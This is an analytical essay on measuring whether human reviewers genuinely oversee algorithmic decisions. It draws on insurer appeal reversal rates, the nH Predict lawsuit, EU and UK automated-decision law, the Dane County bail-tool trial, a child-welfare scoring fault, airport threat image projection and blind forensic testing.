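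Reversal rates also vary by type of care and by insurer. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. For rehabilitation facilities, individual insurers' rates ranged from 14% to 86%. An insurer at 14% may make better first decisions than one at 86%, or it may be less willing to correct its mistakes. An insurer that rejected every appeal would have a reversal rate of zero, and its patients would have no influence on its decisions.

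An auditor could remove the selection problem by having independent doctors decide a random sample of denials again, including uncontested ones. The auditor could also offer help with an appeal to a random group of denied patients. More of them would appeal than in the group that got no offer, and comparing how many denials were overturned in the two groups would show how often the additional appeals succeeded.

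### The alleged 90% in the nH Predict lawsuit

Reversal rates are also central to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. Families of Medicare Advantage patients allege that the company used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, to cut off rehabilitation care that the patients still needed. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others. The families claim that more than 90% of claim denials and over 80% of preauthorization denials were reversed on appeal, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025).

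HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* points out that the 90% figure is a share of challenged denials only, though social media posts have presented it as the AI's "90% error rate". The newsletter, which is critical of the industry, adds that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

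The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that patients never exhaust the appeals process. The company had asked the court to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had not completed that process. If the accusation is true, some reversals were part of a legal strategy and would have happened even if the denial was correct, which makes the reversal rate a less reliable measure of error.

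According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. A low override rate under such a target would be weak evidence of the algorithm's quality, because employees who saw its mistakes would have a strong reason not to report them.

UnitedHealth rejects the allegations, and the 90% figure remains an allegation. The company told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make the coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff, patients and families plan care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law preempted most of the plaintiffs' arguments, but he let claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. In March 2026 a magistrate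 judge ordered the company to hand over information about how nH Predict was built and whether it was meant to replace doctors. That information may help to show what the medical directors did with the tool's estimates, which a reversal rate cannot show. The case then moved towards a decision on whether it can continue as a class action, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

### How law treats routine agreement

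European data-protection law protects people from significant decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. EU data-protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 which, as Rijo (2026) summarises them in *Explaining automated decision-making*, require human involvement to be more than "a token review" for a decision to fall outside this category. If any human click were enough, institutions could avoid the rule by keeping a formal record of one.

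The EU Court of Justice extended the protection in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculated scores, and other companies decided what to do with them. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, so the rule may cover the bureau as well as the lender.

This test is close to a test of whether the lender would have decided differently if the score had been different. A lender that follows the score in 98% of cases may draw strongly on it, or its loan officers may study each applicant's income and debts independently and usually reach the same answer. To find out which, the lender could give its loan officers test applications that differ only in the score. If their decisions change with the score, they are drawing on it.

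The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. A low override rate can also occur because the system is usually right, so an organisation can defend a low rate by showing that its reviewers do assess the cases.

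According to the same guidance, a review may also not be meaningful if the reviewer can use only the data that the system used. This is a sensible design rule, since a reviewer who can talk to the applicant may learn something the software missed. It is less convincing as a test of control, because reviewers can ignore additional data, or notice without it that the software misread a date.

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they offer safeguards such as the right to contest the decision and have a human look at it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. For involvement to be meaningful, according to the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the human should be able to influence the outcome, have authority to alter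 it, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. The human must also review every decision before the organisation applies it, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

These criteria cover both the review and execution steps. Under the draft, organisations should also keep a record of how the human was involved, but another signature could satisfy this. Asking for test results would be more informative. The ban on relying on spot checks doesn't prevent such a test. Each applicant needs a real review, so checking a sample cannot replace it, but a random sample is enough to estimate how well the reviews work.

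Consultation on the ICO's draft guidance on AI and automated decisions closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator expected to publish the final version in the summer, with a statutory code of practice to take effect no earlier than 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. EPIC, a US privacy group, objected in its comments on the draft that a narrow scope could let organisations escape the rules by having a human act on the machine's conclusion. The draft already treats token human involvement as no involvement, but how far this closes the loophole depends on whether anyone can prove that a review was a token one.

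The ICO's work on recruitment suggests that organisations are poor judges of their own human oversight. A government survey cited in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) found that 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated hiring tools between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Most of them described their tools as decision support. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that the evidence it saw pointed to solely automated decisions, because managers often seemed unlikely to look at candidates with low scores.

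Its case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked to make them. Candidates in the same hiring round may therefore have a different legal status depending on the colour the tool gave them.

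An overall override rate would hide this. Suppose the tool marks 100 candidates green and 900 red, and the manager rejects 30 of the green ones after reading their answers carefully. She has overridden 30% of the green marks and none of the red ones, but her overall rate of 3% could be taken as evidence of active review. An excellent candidate whom the tool wrongly marked red had no chance of being noticed. An employer that wants to know whether its managers can correct such mistakes should report the rate separately for each colour, and have someone read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores.

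## Experiments that withhold or corrupt the machine's advice

Researchers can measure how much a machine's advice changes human decisions by withholding it in randomly chosen cases. They can also study the decisions people make when the advice is wrong, either because the software broke down or because the researchers falsified the advice.

These experiments test the review step by changing only the machine's advice and keeping the facts of the case the same. A reviewer who decides on the facts should usually reach the same decision whatever the advice. None of the experiments reverses a decision to see whether the institution carries it out, so they don't test the execution step.

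### A risk score in half of the hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a court commissioner decides the terms on which an arrested person is released before trial. A signature bond requires no payment, while cash bail requires the person to deposit money with the court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

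From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomized trial in the county. Commissioners received the recommendation in a random half of hearings. The researchers could calculate it for the other half too, so they could measure the baseline disagreement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. An earlier version that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) released under the same title gives the counts:

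| Recommendation and decision | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation provided (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool: cash bail; commissioner: signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool: signature bond; commissioner: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| All disagreements | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

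Commissioners who saw the tool's recommendation overrode it in 24.5% of cases, while those who hadn't seen it disagreed with it in 30.1%. Seeing the recommendation therefore moved about 5.6% of decisions into line with the tool. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true figure probably lies between 1.6% and 9.7%. Without the trial, the county would have known only the override rate, which on its own looks like strong evidence of independent judgment, especially compared with the Polish clerks who reportedly changed under 1% of their software's choices.

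Suppose commissioners in two other counties also override 24.5% of the tool's recommendations. In the first county, they would disagree with the tool just as often without seeing its advice, so the advice has no overall effect on how often they agree with it. In the second, they would disagree in 60% of cases without seeing the advice, so it changes more than a third of all decisions.

The 5.6 points are a net figure, so the recommendation changed more than 5.6% of decisions if it moved some commissioners away from the tool's choice and others towards it. If it only moved them towards the tool's choice, they deferred in just under a fifth of the cases in which they would otherwise have disagreed (5.6 divided by 30.1). This fraction measures deference better than the 5.6 points because it excludes cases in which commissioners would have agreed with the tool anyway.

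Commissioners imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. The overall rate barely changed because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out, so comparing only the totals would miss them. When the tool recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the share of people who got it from 43% to 52%. When the tool recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation lowered the share who got cash bail from 15% to 11%, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

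The 5.6-point figure may understate the tool's influence. Commissioners who see the scores in half of their cases may learn how the tool works and start estimating its recommendation in the other half, which would make the two groups more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases had no such effect, and they analysed only first-arrest cases to make this assumption more plausible.

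The trial also gave the score to the prosecution and defence lawyers, not only to commissioners, according to Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. A prosecutor who saw a high score might have asked for cash bail, and the commissioner might have followed the prosecutor without giving the score much thought. The 5.6 points therefore measure the effect of giving the score to commissioners and lawyers together.

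### Judging decisions when some outcomes are hidden

It is harder to find out whether the recommendations improved decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if it gives a signature bond to someone who would then stay out of trouble, or cash bail to someone who wouldn't. If a person with a signature bond commits a new crime, the researchers can record an error. But if the commissioner imposes cash bail, they can't observe what the person would have done with a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

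Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom 700 would stay out of trouble with a signature bond. Nobody knows that the number is 700, but the lottery makes it about the same in both groups. Suppose that commissioners who work without the tool give signature bonds to 560 of these people, and commissioners who see its advice give them to 550. The rest received cash bail they didn't need, which makes 140 people in one group and 150 in the other. The researchers can't observe either number, but they can calculate the difference:

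needless cash bail with advice − needless cash bail without advice = 560 − 550 = 10

The answer would still be 10 if the true total were 600 or 800. The opposite error is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, and the researchers can count it directly in both groups. So they can tell whether advice raises or lowers the error rate without knowing the rate itself.

The calculation depends on the *single-blind* assumption that the arrested person doesn't know whether the commissioner saw the recommendation. More precisely, any effect of the recommendation on his later behaviour must come through the commissioner's decision. If a commissioner told a man that the software had rated him dangerous, and the warning kept him out of trouble, the comparison would count the warning's effect as an effect of the decision. The assumption may not hold perfectly in Dane County, since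 defence lawyers had the score and could have told their clients. This wouldn't affect the 5.6-point estimate, which concerns only what commissioners decided.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate, overall or among men, women, white people or non-white people. The commissioners changed some decisions to match the tool, but their decisions were no more accurate as a result. The researchers also did not find that seeing the recommendations made commissioners better at choosing which ones to override.

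The researchers also compared the commissioners with the tool working alone, although the trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions. Cases where the two agreed don't affect this comparison. Where the tool would have imposed cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, the person's later behaviour shows which of them was right. This is unknown only where the commissioner imposed cash bail against the tool's recommendation. For those cases, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for the tool. They made up less than a third of the disagreements, so the range was narrow enough to be useful.

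The tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the commissioners. Commissioners were clearly preferable to the tool if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a crime. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, but the researchers found no ratio at which the tool was clearly better. Commissioners therefore had good reason to override it often. An agency that pressed them to agree with the tool more often would probably have increased needless cash bail.

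These were interim results, but the conclusion in the summary of the full trial is much the same. Griffin and colleagues found modest, statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, for instance, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. The share of all defendants who committed new crimes was nearly the same in both groups, at 28% and 27%. Missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

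Their best guess is that the tool sorted people poorly by risk and that bail deterred little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with bail. If this is right, even perfect advice could have prevented few crimes.

The trial can't establish how much the commissioners' decisions affected who was locked up, because the researchers varied the advice and not the decisions. The number of jail days didn't change, but the advice led to more cash bail for some people and less for others, so the total could stay the same even if every decision determined whether someone went to jail. But a decision doesn't always determine this, since some people pay their bail and go home, while others with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. To measure the execution step, the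 researchers would have had to vary the bail decisions themselves.

Dane County ended its randomization before these results were available. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), Clark-Bernhardt, a county official, announced that from 3 January 2020 the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. This left no comparison group without the recommendation, so the county could no longer measure baseline disagreement. An agency could avoid this by continuing to withhold advice in a random tenth of cases. With 10,000 cases a year and disagreement rates like Dane County's, it could estimate the effect of the advice each year to within about three percentage points, and so see whether its staff were deferring more to the software over time.

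### A fault in a child welfare tool

Withholding advice shows how much people rely on it, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study this in real cases. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records and estimates the risk that each child will be removed from home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. It shows the worker the highest result as a score from 1 to 20.

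If any child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval, so overriding the tool in these cases takes extra effort and exposes the worker's judgment to a superior.

After the launch, the county discovered that some of its database queries were wrongly returning zeros. The model could therefore treat a parent with several entries in the county's records as having none, so workers saw scores based on false information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were identical or close, but some differed enough to put a case on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold.

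De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This finding alone wouldn't show that workers were correcting the tool's errors. Workers who never looked at the score would also disagree with it more often when it was wrong, because their own judgment would be closer to the correct score. But the researchers also found that workers' decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, which suggests that workers did use the scores and still resisted many of the wrong ones.

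A comparison of three groups of cases could measure how much a wrong score changes workers' decisions. Suppose workers investigate 80% of calls that correctly show a score of 18 and 45% of calls that correctly show a 12. For calls where the fault turned an 18 into a 12, they should investigate about 80% if they ignored the score and about 45% if they relied on it alone. A rate of 70% would mean that the error lowered the rate by 10 of a possible 35 points, so workers resisted about 70% of its possible effect.

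The hotline workers had a good chance of noticing errors because they heard the caller's account and could look up the records the tool was supposed to use to calculate its score. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary would have much less information to check the score against.

The fault was a natural experiment, but it didn't assign wrong scores at random. The zeros affected some kinds of records more than others, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected workers' decisions. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because they can include facts that emerged after the call, such as a change in who was thought to have harmed the child. A worker who already suspected the right person would seem to have spotted a software fault when she had only understood the call. Workers were also supposed to weigh things that the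 tool didn't measure, such as a recent investigation of the same family, so some overrides of correct scores were good decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe another accidental experiment, in which human mistakes in Maryland produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow mistakes in the defendant's favour. Whether people catch an error may therefore depend on its direction, so an auditor who tested reviewers only with wrongly harsh recommendations could overestimate how well they notice mistakes.

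### Advice that is wrong on purpose

Unlike accidents, simulations let researchers choose how wrong the advice is and which cases it affects, and nobody gets hurt if the participants are fooled. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which researchers gave 225 physicians written cases about critically ill neurological patients. Each case came with AI advice, which the researchers had sometimes steered towards a harmful choice. Physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the decisions the researchers had targeted, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

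This effect of 47 percentage points isn't directly comparable to the 5.6 points in Dane County, because the advice there had fewer decisions to change. Commissioners already agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases before they saw its recommendation, so it could change their minds only in the other 30%. It did so in about 19% of those cases. Almost every physician would presumably have rejected the harmful choice without the steered advice. If physicians working alone would choose it 2% of the time, the advice changed the decision in about 48% of the cases where they would otherwise have avoided harm. By this measure, the effect on physicians was still about two and a half times the effect on commissioners, compared with about eight times in percentage points.

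Even 48% may be too high, because the 2.0% comes from physicians who received good advice, which may have prevented mistakes they would have made on their own. If unaided physicians chose the harmful option 10% of the time, the steered advice would have changed the choices of about 44% of the rest. Experiments with corrupted advice should therefore include a group that gets no advice, so that researchers can separate the harm done by bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

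Biased advice can be even harder to catch than harmful advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from simulated AI tools, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. People who worked alone or with an unbiased tool chose candidates of different races at equal rates. Those with a biased tool favoured the same candidates as the tool up to 90% of the time.

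If two candidates are equally qualified, recommending either one is reasonable, so a reviewer who looks at one vacancy at a time has no mistake to find. The bias appears only when someone adds up the recommendations. Asking reviewers to try harder would do little, but an employer could find the bias by comparing the tool's choices across several hundred vacancies.

### Why the results differ

Physicians and recruiters in simulations often followed bad advice, whereas hotline workers resisted much of it and commissioners rejected a quarter of all recommendations. One explanation is that simulations have lower stakes. Accepting a harmful recommendation in a written case injures nobody, but a hotline worker who wrongly closes a case may leave a child in danger and have to answer for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research which found that people show less automation bias when they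 have to account for their decisions. Time pressure and complex tasks tend to increase this bias, so workers in a busy office could show more of it than participants in a calm laboratory, despite the higher stakes.

The kind of judgment also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Studies of prediction, such as whether a defendant will return to court, more often find *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Even the best prediction tool makes visible mistakes, because nobody can be certain what a person will do. The steered medical cases called for clinical judgment, while bail commissioners and hotline workers had to predict behaviour.

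Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), a review in *Man and Machine* of research on risk assessment tools in criminal justice, offers some support for this view. It includes laboratory studies in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. This is close to the 5.6 points in Dane County, although the two measures aren't quite the same. People in laboratories therefore don't always rely heavily on machines, and the type of task may explain more of the difference than the setting does.

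The faults also differed in severity. In Allegheny County, most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so a worker who followed a slightly wrong score would often have made the same decision with the correct one. In the medical study, the researchers had steered the advice towards harm. Even a gross error can be hard to notice when advice is designed to mislead, because the advice can include plausible reasons, whereas errors from a broken database query may clash with facts on the screen. The Allegheny results are therefore only weak evidence that hotline workers would resist a tool that someone had tampered with.

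Professional experience and extra information can help, but not everyone uses them well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on 62 judges who had information that the bail algorithm lacked, only some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

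Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithms have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They also cite a study in which the influence of an algorithm's recommendations on sentencing fell over time. These findings are some evidence against the fear that judges will gradually hand their decisions to software. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and good studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. Most of those tools are simple scoring formulas, and judges might defer more to a system that explains its recommendation in fluent prose.

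The review also shows that compliance rates are easy to misread. It says that judges in the treatment group of the Dane County trial, who saw the recommendations, followed them 70% of the time, but the published counts show that they agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases. The 70% figure matches the agreement rate in the group that never saw the recommendations, so it can't measure compliance.

Frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias either, since a commissioner could still accept nearly every recommendation that is seriously wrong. To test for this, researchers would need enough serious errors to study, but no court would let them falsify recommendations about real defendants without a way to correct the resulting decisions. So far, field evidence on how reviewers handle bad advice comes mainly from accidents like the one in Allegheny County, where the errors were mostly mild.

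## Test cases inserted into ordinary work

An institution cannot safely give its reviewers false recommendations about real people, but it can give them false recommendations about invented people and hide these cases among real ones. These seeded cases test the review step under the usual workload, interruptions and deadlines, which a simulation can only imitate.

### Building and hiding a case

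Suppose the benefits agency wants to know whether its officials notice when a recommendation to refuse a claim is wrong. Its testers need a file with an answer that nobody would dispute. They could take an old claim that several experts agree the agency should pay, change the personal details, and attach a recommendation to refuse it. They must leave in the specialist's report that settles the claim, because without it refusal might be the right decision on the evidence, and the test wouldn't show whether officials notice errors.

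The testers then disguise the file as a real case. It needs a plausible address, a case number in the right sequence and the usual typing errors, and it should reach the official's queue at a random time. The agency records her decision and removes the file before it affects any payment or statistic. Afterwards it tells her whether she caught the error. The testers should also include some files with correct refusals, to identify officials who object to everything.

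### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports test their security staff this way with *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image, so that its real contents still get checked. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't react in time gets a message that she missed an image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

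The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The airport inserted images into 2.9% of bags, drawing on two libraries of about 1,000 images each.

The first thing they wanted to know was how many events it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, because some screeners are lucky and get easy images. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, so it is 0 if scores are pure luck and 1 if luck plays no part. Buser and colleagues split each screener's events at random into two halves and checked how closely the two scores agreed across all screeners. They then used a standard formula to predict how reliability grows with the length of a test. If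 a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For example, if 50 events give a reliability of 0.54, then 100 events give 0.70. The predictions closely matched the airport's data.

About 100 events per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided the average screener caught fewer than 90% of the images. That is adequate for comparing groups, such as teams using different equipment. For decisions about individuals, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 events on average over the four years, while 0.9 took 481. Individual scores matter because EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. A screener who catches 80 of 100 images could plausibly have a true catch rate from 72% to 88%.

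The benefits agency could gather this much data fairly quickly. An official who handles 200 claims a day, 3% of them seeded, will see 100 seeded claims in about 17 working days. At the same seeding rate, a committee that decides one case a week would need decades to produce an equally reliable score for each member.

The scores became less useful over time. In the first half-year, they needed 93 events to reach a reliability of 0.7. In the last half-year, they needed 189, and more than half of the screeners didn't see that many. By then most screeners were close to the maximum score, so their scores varied little. They may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have remembered the images, since the airport was replacing as little as a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. A rising catch rate is therefore weak evidence of better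 review unless the testers keep replacing the cases.

### Checking the scores with real objects

Catching fictional weapons matters only if it reflects the ability to catch real ones. To check whether it does, Buser and colleagues used 1,184 *covert tests*, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests.

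Screeners who scored higher on the inserted images did better in these tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of finding the real object by nearly half (the odds ratio is 1.48 in the paper's text and 1.46 in its results table). For a screener with a 79% chance of finding the object, that would raise it to about 85%, so the difference between an average screener and a good one is modest.

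The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more. The odds of finding the object were about one-eighth as high in the hardest tests as in the easiest. A catch rate depends heavily on who chooses the cases, and an agency that inserted only glaring errors could report an excellent rate without improving its reviews. Outsiders should choose the cases, or at least judge their difficulty before seeing the results.

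The airport's results support the method, with some reservations. Buser and colleagues averaged each screener's scores over the six months before and after a covert test, so they showed that the scores were associated with the test results, but not that they could predict them. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. Screeners also caught a larger share of the fictional weapons than of the real ones, so a screener who catches 90% of the fictional weapons will probably catch less than 90% of the real ones.

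The system also didn't record false alarms properly. It counted the bags that screeners stopped when no image had been inserted, but they stopped many of these for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. Some airport systems avoid this problem by inserting complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones, so that the testers know whether each of these bags should be stopped.

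### Tests that look like tests

The machine adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray image of whatever is in the bag, and the result can look absurd. A gun may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb may float at an angle above a laptop. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had a sample of these images rated for realism. They found visible artefacts in 24% of the images and an unrealistic scene in 26%, and 34% had one or both problems.

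Most of the problems were in images of trays of loose items, 65% of which had an artefact or an unrealistic scene, compared with 8% of images of packed bags. This is encouraging for the method because testers can fix a problem concentrated in one kind of image. Images that raters found unrealistic also tended to show the weapon from an easier angle. Such images may inflate scores both because the weapon is easier to spot and because the screener can notice signs of a test.

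Officials may also learn to recognise seeded paper files if every claim has a perfectly typed form or the same invented employer. Immediate feedback makes this easier, because the official still remembers the file clearly when she learns that it was a test. The airport needs immediate feedback so that the screener can check the real bag, but a benefits agency could wait a month and then report the results together. Officials would learn less from each mistake, but the seeded cases would stay usable for longer.

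### Declared and blind tests in crime laboratories

Forensic laboratories must take regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation, and they usually know when they are being tested because the packaging and paperwork differ from those of real evidence. In 1977, a national study sent laboratories some openly declared test samples and some disguised as routine work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that false positives and false negatives were both more common on the disguised samples. The paper doesn't give the error rates, and laboratory methods have improved since 1977, so this is evidence that declared tests can overstate a laboratory's accuracy, but not of how much they do so today.

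The benefits agency could run both kinds of test to learn why its officials miss errors. Suppose they catch 90% of the errors in declared test files and 50% of similar errors in hidden ones. They know how to find most of the errors but miss many of them in their daily work, so more training would probably achieve little. The agency should look at their workload and incentives instead. If they caught 50% in both, training or better information would be a more promising remedy.

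The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police but is independent of them, has run a blind testing programme since 2015. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, the laboratory grew out of a notorious failure of justice. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, invents a suspect and an offence, gets a real case number from the police records system and picks a real street address from an online map. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the supplier's label and seals the tubes in a standard police kit. For a drugs case, it may mix a pure drug with other substances to resemble what police seize on the street. Several police officers have agreed to let the division request analyses in their names.

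The staff also have to prevent the invented evidence from causing real harm. For fingerprint cases, volunteers from the laboratory registered their prints in the local database under false names. These test cases involve only burglaries, car thefts and similar offences, because examiners search prints from those crimes in the local database but not in the state or federal ones. This keeps a volunteer's prints from turning up in a real investigation elsewhere.

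From 2015 to 2018 the laboratory submitted 973 blind cases and completed 901. Analysts recognised 51 as tests, or just over 5%. This *test recognition rate* is probably a minimum, since the laboratory can't easily count analysts who suspected a test but didn't say so. It is still low enough to suggest that careful testers can disguise most cases, even from specialists who examine the evidence under a microscope. The programme's staff wrote the published accounts of it, so an outside check would strengthen the evidence.

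The firearms results show why testers must decide in advance what counts as an error. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. In Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions in 51 blind cases. But they called many comparisons inconclusive, which the laboratory doesn't count as an error:

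| Truth | Comparisons | Correct answer | Inconclusive | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

Only about a quarter of these comparisons would therefore have cleared a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet. The examiners may have been right to be cautious, because the testers deliberately included damaged bullets and guns that leave poor marks. But an honest inconclusive result can still leave an innocent person under suspicion, and the headline figure of zero errors does not reflect that.

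Also, a false match was possible only in the 143 comparisons between different guns. No errors were observed, but if those comparisons were independent, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 2%, and it could be higher if errors tend to cluster in the same cases.

### Mystery shopping for people who review AI

The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed testing staff who review the output of AI systems, much as shops sometimes hire people to pose as customers and report on the service. The ICO's *AI auditing framework* (2020), a consultation draft, gives the clearest description. It suggests that organisations periodically supply misleading data, so that the AI reaches a conclusion the human reviewer ought to reject, and record whether the reviewer rejects it.

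The idea is still in the ICO's *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit, but the wording is now garbled. The literal instruction is to supply misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. That might be a useful test of whether a reviewer can be talked out of an objection, but it would never test a reviewer who doesn't object to anything. The regulator almost certainly means what it wrote in 2020.

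The regulator lists keeping a log of overrides, with reasons, as one way to meet its expectations, but it presents mystery shopping only as an option to consider. An organisation can therefore follow the main advice by keeping a formal record. Moving mystery shopping into the list of expectations would be a small change to the guidance, and it would give auditors evidence about whether reviewers notice errors.

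Testers should put the misleading data only where the AI reads it, such as the income field in a database, and leave the correct payslip where the reviewer can find it. If they change an applicant's income everywhere in the file, the reviewer will see the false figure too, and will have done nothing wrong by agreeing with the AI. The regulator's draft also lists remedies for organisations whose reviewers do badly: retraining the reviewers, reducing their caseload, redesigning the system or reviewing past decisions again.

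The cybersecurity researcher Ghanem (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software that AI systems write, defend and test. He suggests two indicators of whether human reviewers are still paying attention. One is the *seeded-fault catch rate*, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, which he says organisations should track over time. The other compares how often reviewers override the machine with the machine's measured error rate. Ghanem presents no experiment of his own, so nobody yet knows how well the indicators work together in practice.

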